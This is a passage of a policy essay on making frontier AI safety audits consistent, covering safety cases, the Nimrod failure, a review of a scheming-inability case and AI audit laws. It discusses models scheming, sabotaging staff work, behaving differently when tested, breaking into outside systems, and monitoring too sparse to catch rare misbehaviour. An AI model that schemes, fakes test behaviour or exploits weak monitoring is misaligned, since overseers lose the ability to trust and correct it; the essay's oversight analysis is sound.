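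One difficulty is that AI systems can change quickly. Solarova and colleagues note that traditional audit methods assume that a control which works today will work tomorrow unless somebody deliberately changes it. In Gujarat, the typical repeat visit under the new system came ten days after the auditor's, and a plant's equipment is unlikely to change much in ten days. A company can replace an AI model or its safeguards in that time without telling the second auditor. But AI is easier to recheck than pollution in one respect, because a developer can keep an exact copy of a model and its safeguards for a second team to test a year later, while nobody can measure last month's smoke again. The second team would need proof that the copy was genuine.

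The shortage of auditors is a bigger obstacle to copying the Gujarat reform. Forty-two audit firms worked in the trial area in the first year, more firms wanted to join the new system than it could use, and the engineering colleges that repeated the readings did not compete with them for work. If only three teams were qualified to audit a frontier developer, random assignment would still stop the developer from choosing a favourite, but each team could expect to work for the same few companies repeatedly and might want to stay on good terms with them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors could subcontract or form consortia when no single organisation has all the necessary skills, which would enlarge the pool. Duflo and colleagues say that assignments of more than a year may be better when an auditor needs a long time to learn the client's business, as an auditor of an AI company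 surely would.

There are too few developers to run a trial like Gujarat's by assigning whole companies to different systems, but researchers could randomise individual claims instead. For each claim, a coin toss could decide whether the developer or a central fund chose and paid the auditor. A third party could then recheck a sample from both groups.

AI safety audits differ most from these older audits in that the worst dangers of AI have not happened. Credit raters eventually learn which borrowers defaulted, and the engineering colleges in Gujarat could measure the pollution directly. A second team that repeats an AI safety test can find out whether the first team made up its results, but not whether the test predicts a catastrophe. An accuracy bonus like Gujarat's could do harm, because it would pay auditors for matching the second team's result. If both teams used the same faulty grader,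 both would look accurate, and an auditor who noticed the fault and corrected for it would be paid less.

Smaller incidents could partly fill this gap. AI models have already broken into outside companies' systems during tests, and researchers could compare such incidents with auditors' earlier conclusions about the same models. Over several years, these comparisons would show which auditors' reassurances proved correct, at least for the kinds of failure that happen often enough to be counted.

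## When can a written argument stand in for a measurement?

Researchers can only count failures that have happened, and the worst failures people fear from AI have not. Even 300 years without a catastrophe would show only that the yearly risk was probably below about 1 per cent. Anyone who has to decide sooner must argue from indirect evidence.

Intentions are hard to measure because models can behave the same way in a test for different reasons. For example, neither Claude Opus 5.5 nor GPT-5.5 attacked in the UK AI Security Institute's simulated scenarios, but somebody had to interpret the models' reasoning to find out why.

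A company's judgement under pressure is hard to test. No experiment can show whether a chief executive would delay a profitable release in the week a competitor launched a similar model. An auditor could read the minutes of earlier decisions and interview the people who were overruled, but would have to report a written opinion.

An audit that followed a checklist would be easier to repeat, but it would draw auditors' attention to whatever is easy to see. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, the NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway (2016) recount that a UK committee in the 1970s criticized workplace safety rules that prescribed specific precautions. The committee found that people complied without thinking and missed other ways to reduce risk, and that the rules were often out of date by the time they took effect.

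### The safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The British nuclear industry formally adopted the idea in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). After the committee's criticism, the UK required operators of dangerous sites to make their own safety cases. They had to assess their risks, choose precautions, commission independent audits and reassess when circumstances changed. The UK later extended the system to offshore oil and gas installations and to railways. Aerospace companies and carmakers also use safety cases.

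A safety case starts with a top claim, such as "this lift is safe to use until its next inspection". Sub-claims support it, for example that the cable can hold five times the maximum load and that the brakes will stop the lift if the cable snaps. Each sub-claim needs evidence, such as a certificate from a load test. A *defeater* is a reason to doubt one of these steps, for example that the certificate belongs to a different cable. The author has to answer each defeater or explain why the remaining doubt is acceptable.

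### One claim, written two ways

Suppose a developer claims that Model Z, which its own staff use, is unlikely to undermine their work. The example is invented, though it loosely follows the opening claims of Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, which concern prior expectations, the alignment assessment and the model's inability to undermine that assessment. As narrative reporting, the argument might read:

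> We think Model Z is unlikely to undermine our work. Our staff used its predecessor for a year without serious trouble, and we trained Model Z in a similar way. In extensive testing it showed no sign of working against us. It still struggles with long, complicated tasks, and we expect we would notice if something went wrong.

The table sets out the same argument as numbered premises.

| | Premise | Basis | Evidence | Defeater |
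|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | In 12 months, staff confirmed no case of the previous model deliberately interfering with their work | Measured | Incident log | A case that the log missed or misclassified |
| 2 | Model Z is similar enough for that record to be a guide | Judged | Comparison of how the developer trained the two models | A large change in training or ability |
| 3 | Model Z interfered in none of 1,000 test scenarios | Measured | Transcripts and scoring guide | One confirmed case |
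| 4 | It behaves at work as it does in tests | Assumed | None | Signs that it recognises tests and acts differently |
| 5 | It completes under 5 per cent of a fixed set of long tasks | Measured | Test results | A higher score with better tools |
| 6 | Serious interference would be at least as hard as those tasks | Judged | Signed opinions of three engineers | An example of serious harm from an easier task |
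| 7 | Staff would notice and undo any lesser interference | Judged | Results of internal drills | A drill in which they did not |
| 8 | Neither the model nor its use will change before 1 June 2027 | Assumed | None | A new version or new permissions |

Premises 4, 6 and 8 are missing from the narrative, though the conclusion depends on them. The table also shows that the measurements prove little on their own. The previous model's record matters only if the two models are similar, the test scenarios matter only if the model behaves the same way when doing real work, and the low score matters only if interference is hard.

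The developer also has to state how the premises combine. Premises 1 to 4 support the claim that Model Z will not try to interfere, and premises 5 to 7 support the claim that it would do no serious damage if it did. Either group is enough for the conclusion when combined with premise 8, so an auditor who rejects premise 4 can still accept the conclusion based on premises 5 to 7. Similarly, METR accepted Anthropic's August verdict mainly because the models' abilities were limited. An auditor who relies only on premises 5 to 7 should reconsider as soon as a model does well on the long tasks.

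### The Nimrod's safety case

A structured argument can still be worthless. On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan when leaking fuel met a hot pipe, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, which BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had prepared with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to *The Nimrod Review* of 2009. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to figures from the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

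Haddon-Cave, who led the review, called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so writing the safety case became a "tick-box" exercise (quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*). Premise 1 about Model Z could lead to the same mistake. A year without trouble is some evidence, but staff who already believe the model is safe may stop looking for other evidence.

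In a 2017 speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave described how the manufacturers had handed over the finished Nimrod safety case during a PowerPoint session. Forty per cent of the risks, including the fatal one, had not been closed off or properly mitigated. Few of the people who flew and maintained the aircraft knew that the safety case existed.

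Haddon-Cave found similar faults in military safety cases generally. Their writers set out to argue that an aircraft was safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe, which turned the documents into "self-fulfilling prophesies". Audits didn't help much because auditors tended to check the process rather than the substance. An earlier inquiry into a rail crash had heard that auditors "chase paper trails" and seldom ask whether the safety case itself is adequate.

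Other research suggests that the problem is not limited to a few careless authors. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Holloway and Knight examined three industrial safety cases and found a significant number of logical fallacies. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research showing that it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to write a safety case free of confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes.

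Haddon-Cave nevertheless called safety cases "invaluable" if people use them properly, and recommended renaming them "risk cases" so that writers would stop assuming safety. The Ministry of Defence has since rejected risk cases, according to Feakins and colleagues. But Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation still warns inspectors about the Nimrod's shortcomings in an appendix to its guide, *Safety cases*.

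### Putting a number on confidence

An auditor could give each premise a probability and calculate how far to trust the conclusion. Suppose the auditor is 90 per cent sure of each of the eight premises about Model Z and treats them as independent. The conclusion needs only premise 8 and one of the two routes. The first route holds with probability 0.9⁴, or 0.66, and the second with 0.9³, or 0.73, so at least one holds with probability 1 − (0.34 × 0.27), or 0.91. Multiplying by 0.9 for premise 8 gives about 82 per cent. If the conclusion needed all eight premises, the result would be 0.9⁸, or about 43 per cent.

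Even the 82 per cent is too high, because the routes are not independent. If Model Z behaves differently in tests, premise 4 is false and the low score in premise 5 may be misleading too. A model can also be harmless even if the argument for its harmlessness fails, so the figure is not the probability that Model Z is harmless.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, did a similar calculation for a small part of a safety case about hacking. That part had seven necessary components, so to be 95 per cent confident in the claim, they needed to be 99.3 per cent confident in each (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). They thought such confidence would be very hard to reach for judgements about the future, and harder still for a complete safety case, though separate lines of argument for the same claim might help.

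Somebody also has to supply the probabilities. Barrett, Fox and colleagues propose a Delphi exercise in which language models take the place of the experts, partly to make the estimates reproducible. A second auditor could then get the same numbers, but they could still be wrong if the models all make the same mistake in assessing the evidence.

More elaborate formulas have other problems. Graydon and Holloway examined 12 proposed techniques for calculating confidence in a safety argument, and for nine of them found an example that gave an implausible result. In one example, engineers have good evidence that they have dealt with each of the 21 hazards they identified, and the technique scores the support for the safety claim at 0.80 out of 1. When Graydon and Holloway replaced the evidence on one hazard with evidence that the engineers had probably not dealt with it, the score fell only to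 0.77. That still counted as acceptable, so an aircraft with 20 well-managed hazards and one fatal fire risk could pass.

Relabelling 19 of the hazards as a single hazard then reduced the score to 0.08, although neither the system nor what anyone knew about it had changed. In another technique, reducing confidence that a system's hazard list was complete from 99.9 to 0.1 per cent lowered confidence that the system was safe only from 90 to 86 per cent.

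These examples do not show that every calculation is useless, and researchers have since designed a method to avoid the problems in them. But Graydon and Holloway put the burden of proof on the people who propose a technique. They want evidence that different people get similar results with it, that harmless differences in how someone writes the argument don't change the score much, and that systems with high scores have fewer accidents. Frontier AI has too few comparable accidents for the last test, but researchers could run the first two now.

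### Do reviewers of the same argument agree?

There is little direct evidence on how consistently people rate written arguments. Graydon and Holloway describe an experiment by Cyra and Górski in which 31 master's students rated steps in an argument on a five-point scale, then rated some of the same steps again. A student's two ratings typically differed by 0.6 to 1 point, depending on the type of argument. Two people's ratings would presumably differ at least as much. But these were students judging short examples, and experienced auditors might be more consistent.

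*Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) reports mixed answers from people who certify software when asked whether evaluators in different laboratories reach the same result. One interviewee, who worked with the standard for aircraft software, thought that evaluators in different countries were "doing the same things" after laboratories made a deliberate effort to be consistent. Another warned that without the design evidence, a vendor's wrong argument looks just like a right one. Neither interviewee measured agreement, but their views suggest that reviewers need common training and the underlying evidence, not just the text.

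Presentation can also affect how well reviewers check an argument. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) warns that reviewers who struggle to find the argument may only check superficially how the document looks. Two such reviewers might well reach the same verdict because they both judged the layout.

### Safety cases for frontier models

In a 2025 safety case, Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by *scheming*, meaning covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. To cause such harm, the model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and basic *situational awareness*, an understanding of what it is and the setting it is in. The company's tests suggested that it lacked these abilities.

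Google DeepMind's safety case has the virtue of being simple enough for an outsider to attack. Barrett also led a team of six who spent about four person-months reviewing it, as described in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They praised its clear structure and the decision to publish the tests, but they couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used the argument to make a release decision or had written it as research. Google DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers chose their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion. It also had not specified whether "internal deployment" covered only Google DeepMind or all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees.

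The reviewers then challenged a supporting premise, that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. They gave two counterexamples, both software accidents that involved no concealment. A faulty CrowdStrike update in 2024 crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. A bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012 cost more than $460 million. The second falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, but one good counterexample is enough to refute the premise. Google DeepMind could reply by limiting the premise to deliberate harm, and readers could then judge the narrower premise.

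The reviewers graded the test results in words, from "strong confirmation" to "disconfirmation", because they thought numbers would be too subjective. They found moderate support for the claim that the model lacked these abilities on Google DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked them in real use. Two auditors could disagree about the word "weak" and still agree that the second claim had weaker evidence than the first.

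The safety case also had no expiry condition tied to a measurable change in ability. Google DeepMind expected it to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months. But developers are trying to improve situational awareness because it makes models more useful, and enough improvement would make one of the argument's premises false.

The review also gives slight evidence about how far auditors would agree. All six members first read the safety case separately and listed their doubts. Between them, they found many of the problems that the team later developed, but the more experienced members found more. Two auditors with different backgrounds could therefore start with quite different lists of defeaters. One of the reviewers, Robin Bloomfield, had helped create the method they used, so a team trained in another method might also have looked for different faults.

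Anthropic's risk reports follow a similar pattern of claims and evidence. The first, from 2025, was a practice pilot and was "not currently load-bearing" under company policy because Claude Opus 4 had not reached the relevant threshold (Anthropic, 2025). Since February 2026, the reports have covered models much closer to the company's thresholds.

Feakins and colleagues, who come from traditional safety engineering, think much of the work on AI safety cases uses the term without following enough of the method. They object that this work concentrates on tests done shortly before release. Engineers trust an aircraft engine because of careful decisions throughout its design and manufacture, with testing as only one step. The argument for Model Z has this weakness, since most of its evidence comes from observing finished models. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview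 at least partly answers the objection, with sections on how the company monitored the model's training and checked its training data.

### What makes an argument checkable

An auditor can check an argument without a metric if its author numbers the premises, names the evidence for each, lists the known defeaters, and records in advance what would change the conclusion. A second auditor can then accept or reject each premise separately, and the two can identify exactly which premises they disagree on. For Model Z, the developer could write before testing that one confirmed case of interference would defeat premise 3 and that a score of 5 per cent or more would defeat premise 5. If the model then scored 7 per cent, the developer could still defend its conclusion by the first route, which doesn't depend on premise 5, but it would have to acknowledge that premise 5 had failed.

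Someone other than the author should also look for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail. Barrett's team built three "counter-cases", structured arguments that Gemini was unsafe to deploy. This is a good way to prevent self-fulfilling prophecies, but it is slow. The review took three months, longer than the gap between Anthropic's releases of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 and Claude Fable 5.2 in November.

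Even a sound argument gives little protection if the person approving the release doesn't understand it, and developers can now have an AI system write a plausible safety case. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that decision-makers prepare a statement of what they do and don't understand, and show that they can explain the argument, reason with it, use it to make predictions, challenge it and revise it. The paper includes a draft statement and tests for a fictional robotics company, but no one has taken the tests yet.

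Some of these tests could have definite answers. An auditor could ask Model Z's decision-maker what would follow if the model began to complete half of the long tasks. The right answer is that premise 5 would fail, and so would the second route to the conclusion. The conclusion would then depend on the assumption that the model behaves the same way at work as in tests. Anyone who answered that the risk would still be low because staff would notice has not followed the argument, since premise 7 covers only lesser interference. Such questions would show whether an executive knew what was at stake, though not how that person would act under commercial pressure.

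Some judgements should still be replaced with measurements. The developer of Model Z treats premise 7 as a judgement, but it could run 200 drills and count how often staff noticed the problem and fixed it. An auditor should not accept written reassurance in place of that count. Premise 4 is different because nobody yet has a reliable way to test how a model behaves when it is sure that no one is testing it. An argument may be the best anyone can offer there, and the auditor's report should list the premise as an assumption.

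## What do laws and agreements tell auditors to check?

Several laws and agreements now require outsiders to examine an AI company's safety work, but they rarely specify a test that a model could fail. Most refer to a general standard, such as "the state of the art", or to promises in the developer's own documents. The table compares the six laws and agreements that matter most for frontier models as of December 2026.

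| Instrument | Does it require an outside check? | Against what criterion? | Could two auditors apply it alike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 55 of the EU's AI Act | No, but the European Commission can evaluate a model itself | "Standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" | Not reliably, because they may disagree about what is state of the art |
| The EU's Code of Practice, safety chapter | Yes, with two exemptions | Internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, plus risk tiers that the developer sets | Mostly for reproducibility, less so for validity |
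| California's SB 53 | No | The developer's published framework | For procedures, but not for vague thresholds |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | The developer's published framework | As in California |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Yes, every year | The developer's framework and the law's other duties | As in California |
| The White House accord | Yes, but the accord is voluntary | Whether controls are "operating as intended" | Only if the company has recorded what it intended |

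### Europe

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. Developers must evaluate these models "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". They must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the models secure and test how well they resist attacks.

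Auditors with the training records should be able to agree on whether a model was trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Act sets no comparable threshold for evaluation results. Requiring evaluations to reflect the "state of the art" keeps the rule from going out of date, but auditors have to decide what the phrase covers. One auditor might allow a model ten times as many tokens as another, which can change the result considerably, and both could defend their choice as good practice.

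*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is a voluntary code that developers can follow to show that they comply. A developer may decline to sign, as Meta did in 2025, but must then use other adequate means to show the Commission that it complies.

Appendix 3 of the Code's safety chapter requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A result has internal validity if it reflects the model's behaviour and not a fault in the test, such as an unreliable grader. METR (2025) included all three requirements in a template for companies' frameworks, along with "appropriate safety margins" and state-of-the-art elicitation.

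Two auditors could settle most disputes about reproducibility by running the test again, but disputes about external validity are harder to settle. In the laboratory trial with biology novices, for example, both auditors could reproduce the statistics and still disagree about whether eight weeks in a ready-made laboratory resembles a real attack.

The Code also requires signatories to define measurable tiers of systemic risk, or to use other suitable criteria where tiers don't fit. This is the closest any of the six instruments comes to requiring a real criterion. But each developer chooses its own tiers and decides how much risk is acceptable, so two companies can set different limits for the same danger, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done for automated AI research.

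Signatories also have to bring in independent external evaluators, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They are exempt if they can show that the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the Code, or if they can't appoint a suitably qualified evaluator. Similarity depends partly on benchmark scores, but tests of ordinary size often miss real differences between models. The second exemption is realistic because few teams can do the work, but it may give developers less reason to search hard for an evaluator.

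The Commission could not enforce these rules on developers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. Since then, its AI Office has been able to demand documents (Article 91), evaluate models (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101) (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a Chinese business report). Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

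The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before. By October, Euronews was describing the incidents as a test of the law in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

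Requests for information give the Commission evidence, but they don't show auditors what evidence would satisfy it. A published decision accepting or rejecting a developer's evaluation would be more useful, because it would show how the Commission interprets "state of the art". Such decisions may take a while, since the evaluation unit has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf, which would ease the staff shortage, but the more teams it uses, the more it will need a common protocol.

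The EU's AI Act also depends on companies to report what goes wrong. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about the Hugging Face incident from a company's blog post, according to 高.

### The American states

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a safety framework that includes the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, though they don't have to use any.

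California's law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets a much higher threshold of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars, so an auditor who used OpenAI's definition would miss risks that the law covers. The law applies to a "foreseeable and material risk" of a catastrophe but sets no minimum probability, so two auditors could disagree about whether a one-in-10,000 chance is "material".

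SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that breaks this rule, or fails to follow its own framework, faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

These penalties may give developers a reason to write vaguely. The state could disprove a claim that a model succeeds in fewer than 5 per cent of simulated break-ins, but it would struggle to disprove a claim that the risk is "low". Similarly, a promise of "robust" safeguards is harder to break than a promise to stop 99 per cent of scripted attacks. However, $1 million is a small sum for companies of this size, and many of them wrote vaguely before the law existed.

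*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Companies have most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and gives government bodies powers to verify their claims. According to the report, California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed companies' frameworks must be. If the state accepts a framework that promises to keep risk "acceptable", auditors won't agree on whether the company has kept that promise, however much they verify.

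New York's RAISE Act follows a similar model. It requires developers to publish a framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours, but it does not require them to commission an independent audit.

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, requires frontier developers to commission an independent audit every year and sets rules for what the auditor can access, how records are kept and how results are published. This account comes from *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* by Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that suggested wording for the bill. Developers must also publish, carry out and annually update a framework for catastrophic risk.

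Auditors in Illinois will probably agree on whether a developer followed its procedures. For example, Anthropic's policy requires a risk report every three to six months, and anyone can check the dates. Auditors will have more trouble agreeing on thresholds that depend on words such as "significantly". Because each developer writes its own framework, a company that promises little can get a cleaner audit report than one that promises a lot and narrowly falls short. Readers who compare the published results will need to compare the promises too.

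Two other states are working out who may audit. One is Virginia, where HB 797 told the Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study how to license "independent verification organisations", private bodies that would check developers' compliance. The commission's report was due by 1 November 2026, and Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

California has passed two laws on AI auditing. AB 1405 creates a state registry and bans anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. SB 813 asks a state agency to convene working groups that will set standards and procedures for verification organisations. The registry can keep out unqualified firms, but two registered auditors could still reach opposite verdicts, so agreement between auditors depends mostly on the working groups' standards and procedures. The ban could also cause problems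 for university researchers who want to recheck an audit, if the state defines "audit" broadly.

### The federal framework and the White House accord

The federal government has its own arrangements for testing frontier models, but outsiders can't see the criteria. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for classified benchmarks of AI models, according to AGORA's summary of the order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026). In August the government and the leading companies agreed on a voluntary framework for frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government did not publish the framework. In a September letter to President Trump, published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), a coalition of policy advocates urged the government to release it and objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access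 to frontier models.

The government could keep the test questions secret and still publish the pass mark. Without the pass mark, a customer can't tell whether a model that passed did well or only met a very low standard.

The White House accord, by contrast, is public and short. Trump and the heads of six companies signed it on 29 September 2026, with Elon Musk signing for xAI, which the government's December statement lists under SpaceX. It sets out four layers of control, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

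- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and stop it from hacking into systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

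Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the auditor's task is to assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". The company decides how they are intended to operate. If a developer intends its monitoring to review 1 per cent of its AI agents' actions, and it does, an auditor would have to report that the control operates as intended, even if 1 per cent is far too little to catch a model that misbehaves rarely.

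The accord also concludes that the four layers will give the public confidence that "the technology is operating as intended", which is a much larger claim than one about the controls. News coverage reflects this ambiguity. In The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), the auditors' job is to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. An auditor following that description would test the model, while one following the description in webindia123 could do the whole audit by reading monitoring logs.

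Stan lists the dates that the White House published for these commitments on 3 December. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding", so a company that misses a date would face embarrassment at most.

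The deadline for hiring an auditor therefore falls a month before the deadline for the standards. This makes it hard for the auditor to check the criteria before accepting the job, as ISAE 3000 requires. A careful firm could sign a contract in December that lets it withdraw if the January standards are unsuitable. It could also start with work that needs no criteria, such as learning how the company's monitoring works.

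A less careful firm might help the company write the standards and then audit the company against them. Desai, who criticised the accord for not defining a qualified auditor or independence, warns that a firm's objectivity deserves scrutiny if it helped design the controls it reviews. The accord does not prevent this. Desai wants auditors to disclose their commercial ties before starting work, use defined criteria, explain their methods and submit to independent quality reviews. Desai's firm sells accredited audits and would benefit from such rules, but they are ordinary requirements in accounting, and an AI company's critics would probably ask for the same ones.

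The January standards will be internal to each company, however good the auditors are. Six companies could adopt six different minimums, and a favourable report on one would give readers little basis for comparing it with the others. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, so the differences may narrow.

International statements are even broader. In Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), governments affirm a common responsibility to build advanced AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all". An auditor would need a definition of each term before testing anything.

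### Who might write the missing standards

NIST, the US measurement agency, has proposed a method for designing evaluations. Its draft AI 200-2 describes a "TEVV-Athlon", named after the initials of test, evaluation, verification and validation. An organisation builds its own assessment in four stages. The assessment puts an AI system through a set of events that produce data on the concepts the organisation wants to measure. NIST took comments until 6 October 2026, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

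The draft is meant as an alternative to one-size-fits-all tests, which is good for validity because a hospital and an electricity company face different dangers and should test for different things. But two auditors who each built a TEVV-Athlon for the same frontier model could easily choose different events. One might test break-ins to small networks and the other the discovery of unknown software flaws, so their scores would not be comparable. The framework would make agreement more likely if one auditor designed the assessment and the other reused it unchanged. NIST's draft guidance on benchmark tests, AI 800-2, covers how to run and report them, but it is also voluntary.

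Under the EU's AI Act, developers may rely on the Code of Practice until there is a harmonised standard, a technical document that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A developer that follows such a standard is legally presumed to comply with the duties it covers. That would give auditors a much firmer criterion than "state of the art". However, the standards bodies have concentrated on "high-risk" systems, such as software for hiring, and the EU has postponed its rules for stand-alone systems of that kind until December 2027.

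AI companies may write standards themselves. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) traces the idea to a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who modelled his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that supervises American stockbrokers. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, who chairs the task force, may allow the industry to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards.

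An industry body could work quickly and would know the technology, but it could also choose tests that its members expect to pass. Musk has suggested that rival companies, including Chinese ones, test each other's models before release. This would partly counter the problem, because competitors have less reason to go easy on one another. OpenAI and Anthropic showed in their 2025 pilot that rivals can test each other's models. But if each company had to pass the other's test, they might agree to be lenient.

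Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testing can't change companies' behaviour without other tools. These include measurement standards, ways to tell affected outsiders about failed safety checks, a duty to fix problems, and a clear division of responsibilities. Bogen worries that evaluations will otherwise become a "checkbox exercise". The accord covers some of these tools, since the board committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes problems, but it leaves measurement standards for later.

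Brundage and colleagues modelled their proposed "auditor of auditors" on the PCAOB, the audit regulator that the United States created in 2002 after the collapse of the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen. The PCAOB inspects accounting firms by reviewing a selection of their audits. The AI version would be a non-profit whose standards need final government approval. A separate programme would certify auditors at several levels and in particular specialities.

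Such an inspector could check how consistently auditors work. Suppose one auditor accepts a company's monitoring as adequate after interviewing its staff, while another insists on 200 drills before accepting a similar system elsewhere. Neither auditor would normally see the other's confidential files, nor would the public. An inspector with access to both could point out the difference and require one approach. Over time, these decisions would create a shared interpretation of words like "adequate".

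The comparison with accounting is limited because companies already had detailed accounting rules when the PCAOB began work, so its inspectors could check whether auditors had applied them correctly. Inspectors of AI audits would at first have few rules to enforce and might only check that the paperwork was complete. Brundage and colleagues want the body to innovate as fast as the private sector, which would help, but requiring government approval for each new standard could slow it down.

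Congress is considering three bills that differ on who would set standards for AI models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and require models to meet standards set by the government. The MONITOR Act would require a licence before release and use independent verification organisations for the testing. The FRONTIER Act, which OpenAI supported in an earlier version, would also use these organisations but would set no binding federal safety standards. Outside checks would become compulsory under that bill, but different organisations could still apply different standards. An earlier draft from June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial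 Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), also had a subtitle on independent verification.

### Consistency now, or better methods later?

A common test written into law would help auditors agree and let customers compare companies. But the law could also lock in a bad test, which auditors would have to keep using even after models had memorised the answers. Ziosi and co-authors call the general problem an evidence dilemma. Governments that act too early risk entrenching policies that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm.

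Slow legislation makes the dilemma worse. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, and Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the Act's biggest problem. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November, so several new models could appear between the vote and the first official test.

Lawmakers can avoid part of the problem by setting duties in law without naming specific tests. A law could require developers to state before testing which result would count as failure, keep full transcripts, and let a second team repeat a random sample of the tests. These duties would still make sense if every current benchmark became useless. ISAE 3000 similarly specifies what makes a criterion suitable without choosing one. A regulator could then publish a separate list of approved tests, each with an expiry date, and replace them without waiting for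 the legislature.

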